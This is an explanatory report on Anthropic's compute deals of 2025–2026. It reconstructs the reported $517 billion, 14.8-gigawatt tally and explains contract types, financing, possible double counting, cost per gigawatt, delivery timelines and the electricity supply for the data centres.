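# Anthropic's $517 billion in compute deals: what the figure counts, who finances it and what it shows

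## What an AI company buys in a compute deal

In September 2026 the technology news site The Information added up the contracts for computing capacity that the AI company Anthropic had signed since October 2025. Its article, *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, put the total at as much as $517 billion and at least 14.8 gigawatts. Other outlets soon repeated both numbers, including ServerNews in *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026). The dollar figure covers payments spread over many years under very different kinds of contracts, and the gigawatts measure electric power.

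Compute is the AI industry's term for the computing capacity a company needs to train AI models and run them for customers. A compute deal is any contract under which Anthropic obtains some of that capacity.

### What Anthropic sells, and why it needs so many chips

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text or computer code. The Information tied the rush for capacity to demand that the company had not expected for two products built on Claude. Claude Code writes and edits software for programmers, and Cowork does similar work on office tasks. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must legally weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus of 26 October for its first sale of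 shares to the public, gives that purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". Anthropic (2026) announced the price of the shares on 18 November.

Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, roughly 80% of it from businesses that pay by use, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic charges these businesses by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. Producing each token takes computing, so Anthropic needs more chips as its sales grow.

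An AI company needs computing power first to train a model and then to serve it to customers. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers train it by showing it text, comparing its predictions with what actually came next, and adjusting the numbers to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times, with many thousands of chips working in sync for weeks or months. Once trained, the model answers customers one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through those numbers. This work continues for as long as there are customers, and it peaks during working hours. A coding agent adds to the load because it may read dozens of files and make several attempts before it returns anything to the user.

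Users notice when an AI company runs short of computing capacity. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that growth in consumer use had hurt reliability and performance for its free and subscription customers, especially at peak hours. Much of the same hardware can be used to train models or to serve them, so a company without enough of it has to choose between serving current customers and training its next model.

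Serving paying customers was the smaller part of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 by either account below, but the exact split is unclear. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports compute and infrastructure expense of $8.9 billion for those six months, or 55% of revenue. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports $5.6 billion for the second quarter alone, which is consistent with that total. Kahn, working from the same prospectus, gives $2.4 billion for serving customers over the six months and $9.7 billion for computing and infrastructure in research. These add up to $12.1 billion, more than the $8.9 billion total, so the research figure probably includes costs other than compute.

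### From the chip to the power supply

The chips are accelerators, which do very large numbers of simple multiplications at the same time. An accelerator needs memory, an ordinary processor to feed it work, and a fast network to the other accelerators, and manufacturers increasingly sell all of this as one cabinet-sized system. AMD's Helios, for example, combines AMD's accelerators with its processors and networking equipment, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic will deploy 2 gigawatts of AMD GPUs for Claude*.

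Rows of such cabinets stand in a data centre, a building designed mainly to supply electricity and remove heat. The electricity comes from the public grid, on-site generators, or both. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) estimates that on-site gas plants will supply about 2.5 gigawatts, or about a quarter of the power for Anthropic's contracted sites.

Each link in this chain can have a different owner and a different duration. Global Data Center Hub found five-year chip leases in the prospectus alongside 20-year power and building arrangements. Whoever signs a 20-year arrangement is therefore betting on several generations of chips that nobody has designed yet.

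Anthropic uses four families of accelerator:

- **Nvidia GPUs.** Graphics processing units began as chips for drawing images and turned out to suit AI. Nvidia sells them widely, so they turn up at many of the companies that rent capacity to Anthropic, SpaceX among them.
- **AMD GPUs.** AMD is Nvidia's closest rival in this kind of chip. AMD (2026) announced in July that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of its MI450 series, with the first gigawatt starting in the first half of 2027. Anthropic already used an earlier AMD model.
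- **Google TPUs.** Google designed its tensor processing units for AI from the start. Broadcom, a chip company, is Google's partner in supplying them to Anthropic. ServerNews notes that Anthropic can also operate TPUs itself, without Google's direct involvement.
- **Amazon Trainium.** Amazon designs these for its own cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In April 2026 Anthropic was using more than a million chips of the second generation, both to train Claude and to serve it.

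Anthropic (2026) argued in April that using several chip families lets it match each job to the most suitable chip and makes its service more resilient. It also gives any one supplier less power over the company. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes managing all its compute "as a single, fungible pool", a phrase that Rijo (2026) highlights in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*. Anthropic says the software that assigns work across the pool took years to build.

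The compute is only partly fungible, though. Anthropic can shift work between suppliers, but programs tuned for one family of chip generally need rework before they run well on another, and part of the AMD partnership is a multi-year effort to improve AMD's software. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that an emergency move off the chips Anthropic rents from SpaceX would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, counting spare capacity, re-engineering and slower service.

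### Four ways to obtain compute

An AI company can pay for a computing service, rent the machines, rent the building, or buy both the machines and the building. These options differ first in who owns what.

| Route | Owner of the chips | Owner of the building |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | The cloud company, or a firm that leases to it | The cloud company or its landlord |
| Leased chips | A leasing company or investors' vehicle | Whoever houses the chips |
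| Leased building | Anthropic, or the firm that leases it the chips | A data-centre landlord |
| Outright ownership | Anthropic | Anthropic |

**Cloud service.** A cloud company runs data centres and sells other firms the use of its servers over a network. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the largest, and Nscale of London is one of the smaller ones. Nscale agreed to supply Anthropic with around 460 megawatts (0.46 gigawatts) for roughly $45 billion over six years, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (2026). The cloud company obtains, houses and repairs the chips, and it usually bears the loss if they lose value sooner than it planned.

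Who bears the risk of weak demand depends on the payment terms. Under a minimum-spend commitment, the customer bears it, because it promises a fixed sum over a period even if it uses less. Kahn reports that Anthropic owes much of its cloud spending on that basis. Under a contract for cancellable capacity, one side or the other can end the deal early by giving notice. SpaceX's share-sale document, quoted in Willison (2026), describes agreements of May 2026 under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either party can leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore leave SpaceX with a great many idle GPUs, and SpaceX could take the GPUs back for its own models, giving Anthropic three months to find others.

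An **equipment lease** is a contract to rent chips and servers that another party owns. The tenant gets particular machines instead of a service, and has to arrange a place for them and someone to run them. The owner, which pays for the machines up front, is often a special-purpose vehicle, a company whose only business is to borrow money, own a set of assets and lease them out. Epoch AI, a research group, describes one that owns more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, borrows from institutional investors and services the debt with Anthropic's lease payments. Broadcom supports most of that debt, but only if there is a default.

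Anthropic owes the rent whether or not it uses the chips. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders could lose whatever Broadcom does not cover. The owner bears the resale risk, because the accelerators are typically five years old when the lease ends and their value will depend on the market at that time.

With **a leased building**, a data-centre landlord builds and owns the shell, cooling and power connection, and the tenant fills it with machines. TeraWulf is one of Anthropic's landlords. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites a 20-year lease of roughly 401 megawatts at a TeraWulf campus in Kentucky, for delivery across 2027 and 2028. Global Data Center Hub compares the arrangement to a shopping mall, where a store chain signs a long lease before construction and the developer uses that lease to get a bank loan. The landlord's lenders therefore depend on the tenant being able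 to pay rent for many years. They may want a credit backstop, which is a promise by a stronger company or bank to pay if the tenant does not. Baltimore Star's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* described talks in June 2026 about financial support from Google for Anthropic's leases, which would be a backstop of this kind.

This route gives Anthropic more control and makes it less reliant on cloud companies that sell competing models, but Anthropic must fill the building with chips and replace them as they age. It calls its version Anthropic Direct. Forlini describes the scheme as essentially standing up its own data centres, though partners secure the land and power and manage the sites, and Anthropic leases the chips as well as the buildings. A gigawatt can therefore involve two contracts, one for the chips and one for the building, so a tally of deals should include the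 money from both but count the gigawatt only once.

A company that buys its own chips and buildings pays upfront, with its own cash or borrowed money. It owes no rent when machines sit idle, and it keeps whatever the equipment is worth later. But it bears the whole loss if demand disappears or a better chip arrives. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy on a large scale because their older businesses bring in the cash.

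Nearly all of Anthropic's capacity belongs, or will belong, to someone else. Global Data Center Hub found that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that as of 30 June it had about $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet begun. The first figure is cash already spent and the second is rent due over the coming years, so the ratio between them means little, but the gap is too wide for that difference alone to explain. Anthropic expects its own capital spending to grow, along with its leases.

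### The two units: gigawatts and annualised revenue

A gigawatt is one billion watts. It is a unit of power, the rate at which equipment draws electricity. The industry measures the size of data centres in gigawatts because electricity often limits them. A gigawatt of capacity means enough computing equipment to draw that much power.

Better Data Center Project estimates that 9.6 gigawatts could supply about 7 million homes, or about 730,000 homes per gigawatt. PitchBook lists Colossus, the SpaceX data centre whose GPUs Anthropic rents, at more than 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 megawatts. That is just under 1,400 watts per GPU, if the power figure includes the processors, networking and cooling around the GPUs. At that rate, a gigawatt would run about 730,000 GPUs, so one GPU with its share of the surrounding equipment draws about as much power as one household.

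The calculation would give a different result for other chips. Newer accelerators tend to draw more power each and do more computing per watt, so a gigawatt that comes online in 2028 should deliver much more computing than one from 2024. The price of a gigawatt also varies.

Annualised revenue, which companies often call run-rate revenue, is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, or $46.4 billion annualised. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or $67.2 billion annualised. Anthropic had not earned either annualised amount in any year, and each assumes that sales stay at that quarter's level for a full year.

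When a company is growing this fast, its run-rate revenue depends heavily on which period is annualized. On 6 April 2026, Anthropic put its run-rate revenue above $30 billion. Subtracting second-quarter revenue from first-half revenue leaves about $4.7 billion for January to March, which is less than $19 billion a year. Anthropic most likely annualized revenue from its latest month or weeks, when sales were already far above the quarter's average.

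The headline price of a compute deal usually covers the whole contract, so it has to be converted to a yearly figure before it can be compared with annualised revenue. Nscale's $45 billion deal over six years averages $7.5 billion a year. SpaceX's original terms of $1.25 billion a month come to $15 billion a year, or about a third of Anthropic's annualised revenue for the second quarter of 2026.

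## What the $517 billion tally counts

The Information calculated the $517 billion figure from public statements and earlier news reports, and published it on 6 September 2026. Anthropic did not publish the figure, as the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) pointed out in *AI* three days later. The Information's article is behind a paywall, so most people know its contents only through other outlets. One of the fullest summaries, 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives dollar and power figures for most of the larger deals.

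By that account, $517 billion is the most Anthropic might spend under these deals over about ten years on cloud capacity, chips and data-centre leases. Anthropic may have signed other, undisclosed deals, and it may never use some of the capacity it has signed for. The count also leaves out 1 to 2 gigawatts that Anthropic secured before October 2025. ServerNews attributes that figure to an unnamed source. Including this capacity would bring the power total to roughly 16 or 17 gigawatts.

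The tally is therefore a maximum for the deals it includes, and probably a minimum for everything Anthropic had signed by then. Some news coverage left this out. Wallstreetcn's headline describes Anthropic as "locking in" $517 billion of compute. ServerNews's headline describes deals worth $517 billion for the supply of 14.8 gigawatts, as if they were a single order with a single price. Dividing the two totals gives about $35 billion per gigawatt, but this figure means little because they probably cover different sets of deals.

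ServerNews also names a dozen counterparties. Many of the names link to its own earlier stories, so its list may be wider than The Information's. ServerNews mentions more than a dozen letters of intent for data-centre leases too, and Particle.news' *Anthropic Signs Preliminary Leases for Over 1GW of U.S. Data Center Capacity* put their total at more than a gigawatt. A letter of intent usually leaves both sides free to withdraw. The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal* reports that Microsoft signed one in March 2026 for the West Virginia campus where Nscale will now house Anthropic's capacity, but withdrew that summer. A count of signed contracts should exclude such letters, and it is possible to reach 14.8 gigawatts without them.

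### How the total grew

In December 2025 Anthropic told investors it would spend $180 billion renting servers through 2029. By then it had announced three of the deals in the tally. On 23 October Google Cloud (2025) said Anthropic would get access to up to a million TPUs, with well over a gigawatt of capacity coming online in 2026. Anthropic valued the expansion at "tens of billions of dollars". On 12 November Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in data centres in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a young cloud company. Six days later it committed to buying $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service (Anthropic, 2025). The $180 billion presumably includes at least some of this spending, so it overlaps with the $517 billion.

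Demand for Claude Code and Cowork then grew faster than planned. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and had passed $30 billion by early April 2026. Anthropic also reported that the number of business customers spending more than $1 million on an annualised basis had doubled to over 1,000 in less than two months.

The two largest deals came in April. On 6 April Anthropic signed a deal with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity starting in 2027, but gave no price. A month later, Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) relayed a report that Anthropic would pay Google $200 billion over five years for cloud computing and chips. On 20 April Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's cloud, for up to 5 gigawatts. Nearly 1 gigawatt of Amazon capacity was due to be running by the end of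 2026.

SpaceX could deliver much sooner. On 6 May Anthropic said it would take all the capacity of the Colossus 1 data centre within the month, and it doubled the five-hour usage limits for Claude Code's paying subscribers the same day. SpaceX disclosed the price later, in its share-sale document. *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal 凤凰网 (ifeng), reports that the agreements also cover a second data centre, Colossus 2.

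Over the summer, Anthropic turned to AMD and smaller suppliers. Forkast describes a six-year deal with Volta Infra for hydro-powered capacity in Norway. The $45 billion Nscale contract came in late August. Less than a week later, Anthropic agreed to pay the cloud company Lambda $35 billion for capacity at a site in Texas, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude*, which cites Reuters. About 85% of the roughly $524 billion in deals with a known price dates from April to August 2026.

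The tally is nearly three times the December plan, but it also covers a longer period. Spread evenly, the plan comes to $45 billion a year over 2026 to 2029, and the tally comes to $52 billion a year over ten years. The ten-year average understates how much the yearly bill has grown, because several of the big contracts are much shorter than ten years. If Anthropic paid for each deal in equal yearly amounts, Google, SpaceX, Amazon and Nscale alone would cost it $72.5 billion in a year when all four contracts were running, such as 2028. Actual payments will be more uneven, since they should rise as capacity arrives.

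The table lists the deals by date. It relies on announcements by Anthropic and its counterparties where they exist and on news reports otherwise. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Date | Counterparty | Dollars | Gigawatts | Term | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Oct 2025 | Google | "Tens of billions" | Well over 1 | — | Google Cloud; Anthropic |
| 12 Nov 2025 | Fluidstack | $50 billion | — | — | Anthropic |
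| 18 Nov 2025 | Microsoft | $30 billion | Up to 1 | — | Anthropic |
| 6 Apr 2026 | Google and Broadcom | None announced; $200 billion reported for Google | 5 | 5 years (reported) | Anthropic; Semafor |
| 20 Apr 2026 | Amazon | More than $100 billion | Up to 5 | 10 years | Anthropic |
| 6 May 2026 | SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month, up to $45 billion | More than 0.3 (Colossus 1 only) | To May 2029 | Anthropic; Wallstreetcn |
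| July 2026 | AMD | — | Up to 2 | — | AMD |
| By Aug 2026 | Volta Infra | $10 billion | 0.133 | 6 years | Forkast |
| By Aug 2026 | Riot Platforms | $9.1 billion | 0.191 | 20 years | ServerNews; Channel Insider |
| Aug 2026 | Nscale | $45 billion | About 0.46 | 6 years | Channel Insider |
| Aug 2026 | Lambda | $35 billion | About 0.35 | — | Tom's Guide |
| — | TeraWulf | — | 0.401 | 20 years | Wallstreetcn; Cape Fear Advisors |
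| — | Akamai | — | — | — | ServerNews |
| — | CoreWeave | — | — | — | ServerNews |

Three of these entries need some explanation.

Channel Insider lists "a $5 billion server deal" with AMD, apparently mistaking an investment in Anthropic for a purchase by Anthropic. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, reports that AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. The price of the AMD chips remains unknown.

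**SpaceX.** The $45 billion equals 36 full monthly payments, but SpaceX charged a reduced rate in May and June 2026 while the capacity ramped up. The other 34 payments total $42.5 billion, so the contract as first disclosed was worth between $42.5 billion and $45 billion. Anthropic's draft prospectus later put the maximum at $84.5 billion.

**Google and Broadcom.** In its May list of deals, Anthropic put this agreement at 5 gigawatts. Broadcom said in a US securities filing, quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*, that Anthropic will get about 3.5 gigawatts through Broadcom, as part of a larger amount. The two figures are compatible if Anthropic gets the other 1.5 gigawatts by another route. Broadcom added that Anthropic's use of the capacity depends on Anthropic's "continued commercial success", which is one reason some of it might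 go unused.

### Rebuilding the total

The published summaries do not include The Information's full arithmetic, but they give enough figures to attempt a reconstruction. The largest component is Amazon and Google together, at 11 gigawatts and more than $300 billion. Amazon's 5 gigawatts, the 5 from the April agreement with Google and Broadcom, and roughly 1 from Google's October deal add up to 11. Amazon's $100 billion and the $200 billion reported for Google add up to $300 billion.

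The next table adds the other large deals. It lists a deal's power only where that power counts toward the 14.8-gigawatt total, and a price only where Wallstreetcn or another outlet reports one.

| Counterparty | Gigawatts | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Google | 11 | Over 300 |
| Microsoft | About 1 | 30 |
| AMD | 2 | — |
| Nscale | 0.46 | 45 |
| Lambda | — | 35 |
| TeraWulf | 0.401 | — |
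| SpaceX | — | 45 |
| Fluidstack | — | 50 |
| **Total** | **About 14.86** | **Over 505** |

The power column's total is very close to the published figure of "at least 14.8" gigawatts, but that does not prove that The Information used these deals. Replacing TeraWulf's 0.401 gigawatts with SpaceX's 0.3 gives 14.76, which also rounds to 14.8. Both combinations leave out some deals. The table omits SpaceX, Lambda and Volta, which together would add almost 0.8 gigawatts.

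The Lambda deal is the clearest sign that the dollar and power totals cover different deals. Wallstreetcn values the Nscale and Lambda contracts together at $80 billion, for at least 460 megawatts, but the Nscale deal alone is 460 megawatts. Lambda therefore seems to add $35 billion to the dollar total without adding its 350 megawatts to the power total.

The reverse most likely happened with AMD, where The Information counted the gigawatts but left the price blank, as AMD and Anthropic had. The dollar column reaches $505 billion without AMD, which leaves at most $12 billion for everything else, and 2 gigawatts of AMD systems would cost far more than that. Parekh's rule of thumb is at least $50 billion for a gigawatt of AI data centre. The Energy Mag's figures for the Nscale campus put chips at $47 billion of a projected $71 billion, or about two thirds. At those rates, the AMD chips alone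 would cost about $66 billion. This estimate is crude, but it would have to be more than five times too high for AMD to fit in the remaining $12 billion.

The remaining $12 billion can't cover all the smaller deals with known prices. Either Volta's $10 billion or Riot's $9.1 billion would fit, but including both would bring the total to $524 billion. Unless The Information used a lower figure for one of the other deals, it left out Volta, Riot or both.

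Even when a deal appears in both columns, its dollars and gigawatts may not cover the same things. Wallstreetcn describes the Microsoft contract as at least $30 billion for about a gigawatt. But Anthropic's announcement says the company has committed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity "and to contract additional compute capacity up to one gigawatt". On a literal reading, the gigawatt would cost extra. The dollars can also buy things that the gigawatts do not measure. Amazon says its $100 billion includes tens of millions of cores of Graviton, its ordinary processor, alongside the AI chips.

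A few weeks after the tally, Reuters reported from Anthropic's draft prospectus that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, as KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* relays. The near match with the $517 billion tally is probably a coincidence, because the draft's figure is a minimum for six partners, while the tally is a maximum for a longer list.

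### Whether the tally counts anything twice

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that companies may be "double counting" in their AI data-centre deals, according to Zuhair's *Some of These AI Deals Seem a Little Bit Fishy*. Anthropic's risk of double counting comes mostly from capacity covered by two contracts, one for the chips and one for the building.

Fluidstack is a good test because Epoch AI has traced both halves. In August 2026 it found $34.5 billion of debt for more than 1 gigawatt of TPU systems, and about $15.2 billion for five data centres that will house Anthropic's equipment:

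| Site | Developer | Gigawatts for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 0.378 |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 0.207 |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 0.168 |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 0.245 |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 0.430 |

These sites total 1.43 gigawatts. If The Information had counted both the sites and the Google chips that go inside them, its power total would be about a gigawatt too high. It probably did not count both, since the reconstruction reaches 14.8 gigawatts without including any power for Fluidstack.

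TeraWulf's separate lease in Kentucky is more doubtful, because it covers only a building. If the chips for it come out of the AMD or Google orders, the reconstruction in the table counts 0.4 gigawatts twice, which is under 3% of the total. The alternative reconstruction, with SpaceX in place of TeraWulf, avoids this double counting.

Double counting is harder to rule out for the dollars. Epoch AI's two sums total just under $50 billion, and it treats both as financing for the $50 billion buildout that Anthropic announced in November 2025. On that reading, the $50 billion already includes a large amount for TPUs. If the $200 billion reported for Google covers the same TPUs, the tally counts them twice. Anthropic gave some reason to suspect this in April, when it called the Google and Broadcom agreement "a major expansion" of the $50 billion commitment. The overlap would be around $35 billion,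 or 7% of the tally. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI measured what investors will lend, while the tally measures what Anthropic will pay.

The tally may also undercount Anthropic's commitment to Broadcom. Semafor lists a further $63 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay Broadcom by 2027, separately from Google's $200 billion. Adding it to the reconstruction would give $568 billion, so The Information cannot have counted it in full on top of the rest. Its reporters may have treated it as part of the Google figure, because Broadcom supplies Google's chips. Parekh reported in October that the draft prospectus later listed the two separately, with $111 billion for Google Cloud and more than $160 billion for TPUs from Broadcom. Together these exceed the $200 billion by at least $71 billion, about twice the possible overlap with Fluidstack. Since the AMD deal's price is also missing, the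 tally looks more likely to be too low than too high for the deals that were public at the time.

The Lambda contract carries a different risk, which is double counting in industry-wide totals. Hut 8 is developing the site, and Nvidia reportedly holds the lease on it, supplies the chips and owns part of Lambda, according to Vested Finance's *Anthropic’s $35 Billion Cloud Deal Shows Just How Expensive the AI Race*. Anthropic pays Lambda once, so its $35 billion belongs in the tally once. But Hut 8 can announce a lease, Nvidia a chip sale and Lambda a cloud contract, all for the same 350 megawatts. Adding up those announcements would count much of Anthropic's money two or three times.

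## What 14.8 gigawatts of contracted capacity means

Most of the 14.8 gigawatts in the tally do not exist yet. In November 2026, the largest operating data centre used only by Anthropic could power about 1 gigawatt of computing equipment. Much of the rest was under construction or had no publicly known site, and Anthropic may never order some of it.

### Four meanings of a gigawatt figure

A gigawatt figure in the news can describe an upper limit, a signed contract, a finished building or machines at work.

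More than half of the 14.8 gigawatts is stated as an upper limit. In April 2026, Anthropic described its capacity from Amazon as "up to" 5 gigawatts, and the same wording applies to the 2 gigawatts from AMD and the 1 gigawatt from Microsoft. Anthropic's later funding announcement gives "five gigawatts", without "up to", for the agreement with Google and Broadcom, though Broadcom has said that Anthropic's use of that capacity depends on Anthropic's commercial success.

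The parties can sign a contract before anyone has chosen a site. Better Data Center Project could link only 5.9 to 9.6 of about 15 contracted gigawatts to particular data centres, which leaves roughly a third to three fifths of the capacity without a known site.

Built capacity grows in stages. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that New Carlisle, an Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic, could run 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in November 2026 and will reach 1,925 megawatts in 2028, so an article could give either number for the same campus. Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and visible cooling equipment, and about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

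Epoch AI estimates that finished data centres also draw only 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

All four kinds of figure can refer either to the computing equipment alone or to the whole site, which includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI usually converts computing power to whole-site power by multiplying by 1.2 for the big cloud companies and by 1.4 for everyone else. The Louisiana campus that Hut 8 is building for Anthropic's chips will draw 330 megawatts to deliver 245 megawatts of computing, according to Parekh, which is a ratio of 1.35.

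Deal announcements often leave out whether a capacity figure covers power for the whole site or only for the computing equipment. If the tally's 14.8 gigawatts are whole-site power, the computing equipment gets only 10.6 to 12.3 gigawatts. If they cover only the computing equipment, the sites will need 17.8 to 20.7 gigawatts.

### What a gigawatt costs

The deals in the tally average about $35 billion per gigawatt, but their prices per gigawatt differ by a factor of five. The table shows the price per gigawatt for four deals, then divides it by the length of each contract.

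| Deal | Term | Dollars per gigawatt, full term | Dollars per gigawatt per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nscale | 6 years | $98 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Volta Infra | 6 years | $75 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Riot Platforms | 20 years | $48 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Amazon | 10 years | $20 billion | $2 billion |

Nscale's price is about five times Amazon's over the full contract term. The length of the contracts doesn't explain the gap, because Amazon's contract is longer, which makes Nscale's price about eight times Amazon's per year.

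Much more of the price difference comes from what each deal includes. Peterson (2026), in *Anthropic*, a note for the investment research firm 22V Research, puts the recent Nscale and Lambda deals at about $16 million per megawatt per year, or $16 billion per gigawatt. That pays for a full service on Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems. At that rate, Lambda's $35 billion would buy its 350 megawatts for about six years. A powered shell, meaning a building with electricity but no chips, costs about $2 billion per gigawatt per year. Riot's price is close to that, which suggests that Riot is supplying a building and that the chips will come from elsewhere.

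Amazon's deal includes chips, yet $20 billion per gigawatt is the price of an empty shell, so it can't be the real price. The figure comes from dividing the least Anthropic has promised to spend, "more than $100 billion", by the most capacity it might get, 5 gigawatts. The capacity will also arrive gradually, but even if Anthropic had only half of it on average over the ten years, the price would be $4 billion per gigawatt per year, a quarter of Nscale's. At Nscale's rate, $10 billion a year would rent about 0.6 gigawatts. Anthropic will probably either pay Amazon far more than $100 billion or take far less than 5 gigawatts.

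The type of chip matters too, though probably less. Amazon designs its own accelerators, so it doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on them. Google's TPUs also look cheaper to rent than Nvidia's systems. Anthropic plans to use TPUs at the Louisiana campus. Parekh relays an estimate by Christian Okoye of Occam Edge that Anthropic might pay a cloud company about $200 million a month for chips to fill the campus, which works out to $9.8 billion per gigawatt per year.

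Judging by construction costs, Anthropic will probably pay more than $517 billion if it takes all the capacity. Parekh's rule of thumb is that each gigawatt takes at least $50 billion to build, and Parekh calculates that 15 gigawatts would take more than $750 billion. The borrowing that Epoch AI traced for the Fluidstack buildout comes to at most $34.5 billion per gigawatt for TPU systems and about $10.6 billion for buildings. The total of about $45 billion per gigawatt is not far below Parekh's figure, and it leaves out whatever the owners paid from their own funds. Suppliers have to recover these costs, though they can later rent some of the equipment and buildings to other customers.

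### When the capacity is due

The most detailed public schedule comes from Measured AI, a newsletter about AI construction. Its projections, which Parekh reported in October 2026, drawing on The Information, were 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028. The 2025 figure matches the one Anthropic reported, according to Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B*. The same article describes an OpenAI document for investors that estimated Anthropic would have only 7 to 8 gigawatts before the end of 2027. OpenAI had a reason to give a low number, and it seems to have written the document around April, before several of Anthropic's deals.

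Broadcom expects much more. On an earnings call on 2 September 2026, its chief executive, Hock Tan, said he expected Anthropic to deploy 1 gigawatt of TPUs in 2026 and another 5 in 2027, according to StatementDog's transcript, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026). For 2028, Tan saw a "clear line of sight to deliver an incremental 10 gigawatts".

That makes 16 gigawatts from Broadcom alone, more than the tally's total for all suppliers. The tally includes only about 6 gigawatts of TPUs, so most or all of the 2028 amount must be business Broadcom expects beyond those deals. "Line of sight" is a forecast, so Anthropic may or may not have signed an order.

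The forecast for 2027 is also hard to reconcile with Measured AI's schedule, which adds 4.5 gigawatts that year from all suppliers combined. The gap could be explained if chips shipped in 2027 start running in 2028. Tan's description of the 5 gigawatts in June as "beginning in 2027", reported by MarketBeat, is consistent with that explanation. In September, he also warned that customers might not have deployed all the chips Broadcom expects to ship over the next two years, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026).

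Anthropic's first gigawatt of leased TPUs, which Broadcom assigns to 2026, may show such a lag. Lenders are paying for it in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid around $24 billion of the $34.5 billion by summer 2027. If the payments keep pace with deliveries, about 30% of that gigawatt will still be undelivered then.

### How much is running now

Nobody outside Anthropic and its suppliers can measure its whole fleet, but there are three partial checks.

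The first uses figures for December 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was then using the equivalent of 1.19 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used older GPU, with a plausible range of 0.84 million to 1.72 million. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million and reported 1.9 gigawatts. At the same ratio of power to computing capacity, Anthropic's chips would need 1.3 gigawatts, close to the 1.4 it reported.

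In November 2026, the three known sites give Anthropic between 1.3 and 2.6 gigawatts. New Carlisle has just over 1 gigawatt, and Colossus 1 has more than 0.3, according to PitchBook. The rest of the range depends on Anthropic's share of Colossus 2, which has about 1.25 gigawatts. Epoch AI lists three users there: Anthropic, SpaceX's own AI business and the coding company Cursor. The total excludes whatever Anthropic rents inside Google's and Microsoft's clouds, where outsiders can't easily tell one customer's machines from another's. Google alone had promised well over a gigawatt during 2026.

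Anthropic's spending suggests a similar amount of capacity. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion annualised. That would pay for 2.5 gigawatts at $16 billion per gigawatt per year, or about 4 gigawatts at Okoye's $9.8 billion.

Anthropic could therefore reach five gigawatts by the end of 2026, but that looks optimistic unless the schedule counts whole-site power. The later targets are much harder to judge. To reach 15 gigawatts in 2028, Anthropic would need about as much computing capacity as the 15.7 gigawatts that all 99 AI data centres in Epoch AI's database had in late November 2026.

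### Where the electricity comes from

Better Data Center Project published a case study of Anthropic's power supply on 16 November 2026. It mapped the data centres where Anthropic has contracted capacity, then worked out which power plants would supply each one. Some sites will have their own gas generators. For the rest, the project looked for plants on the local grid that would probably run more to meet the extra demand.

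It estimates that gas will provide about 87% of the power for Anthropic's US sites in 2028, and coal about 11%. It found direct commitments by Anthropic to renewable energy in Norway and Canada, but none in the United States. Anthropic has said it is working to add geothermal, wind and solar power.

The study's central estimate is 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2028, within a range of 17 to 38 million. For comparison, California's power plants emitted 31.1 million tonnes in 2024.

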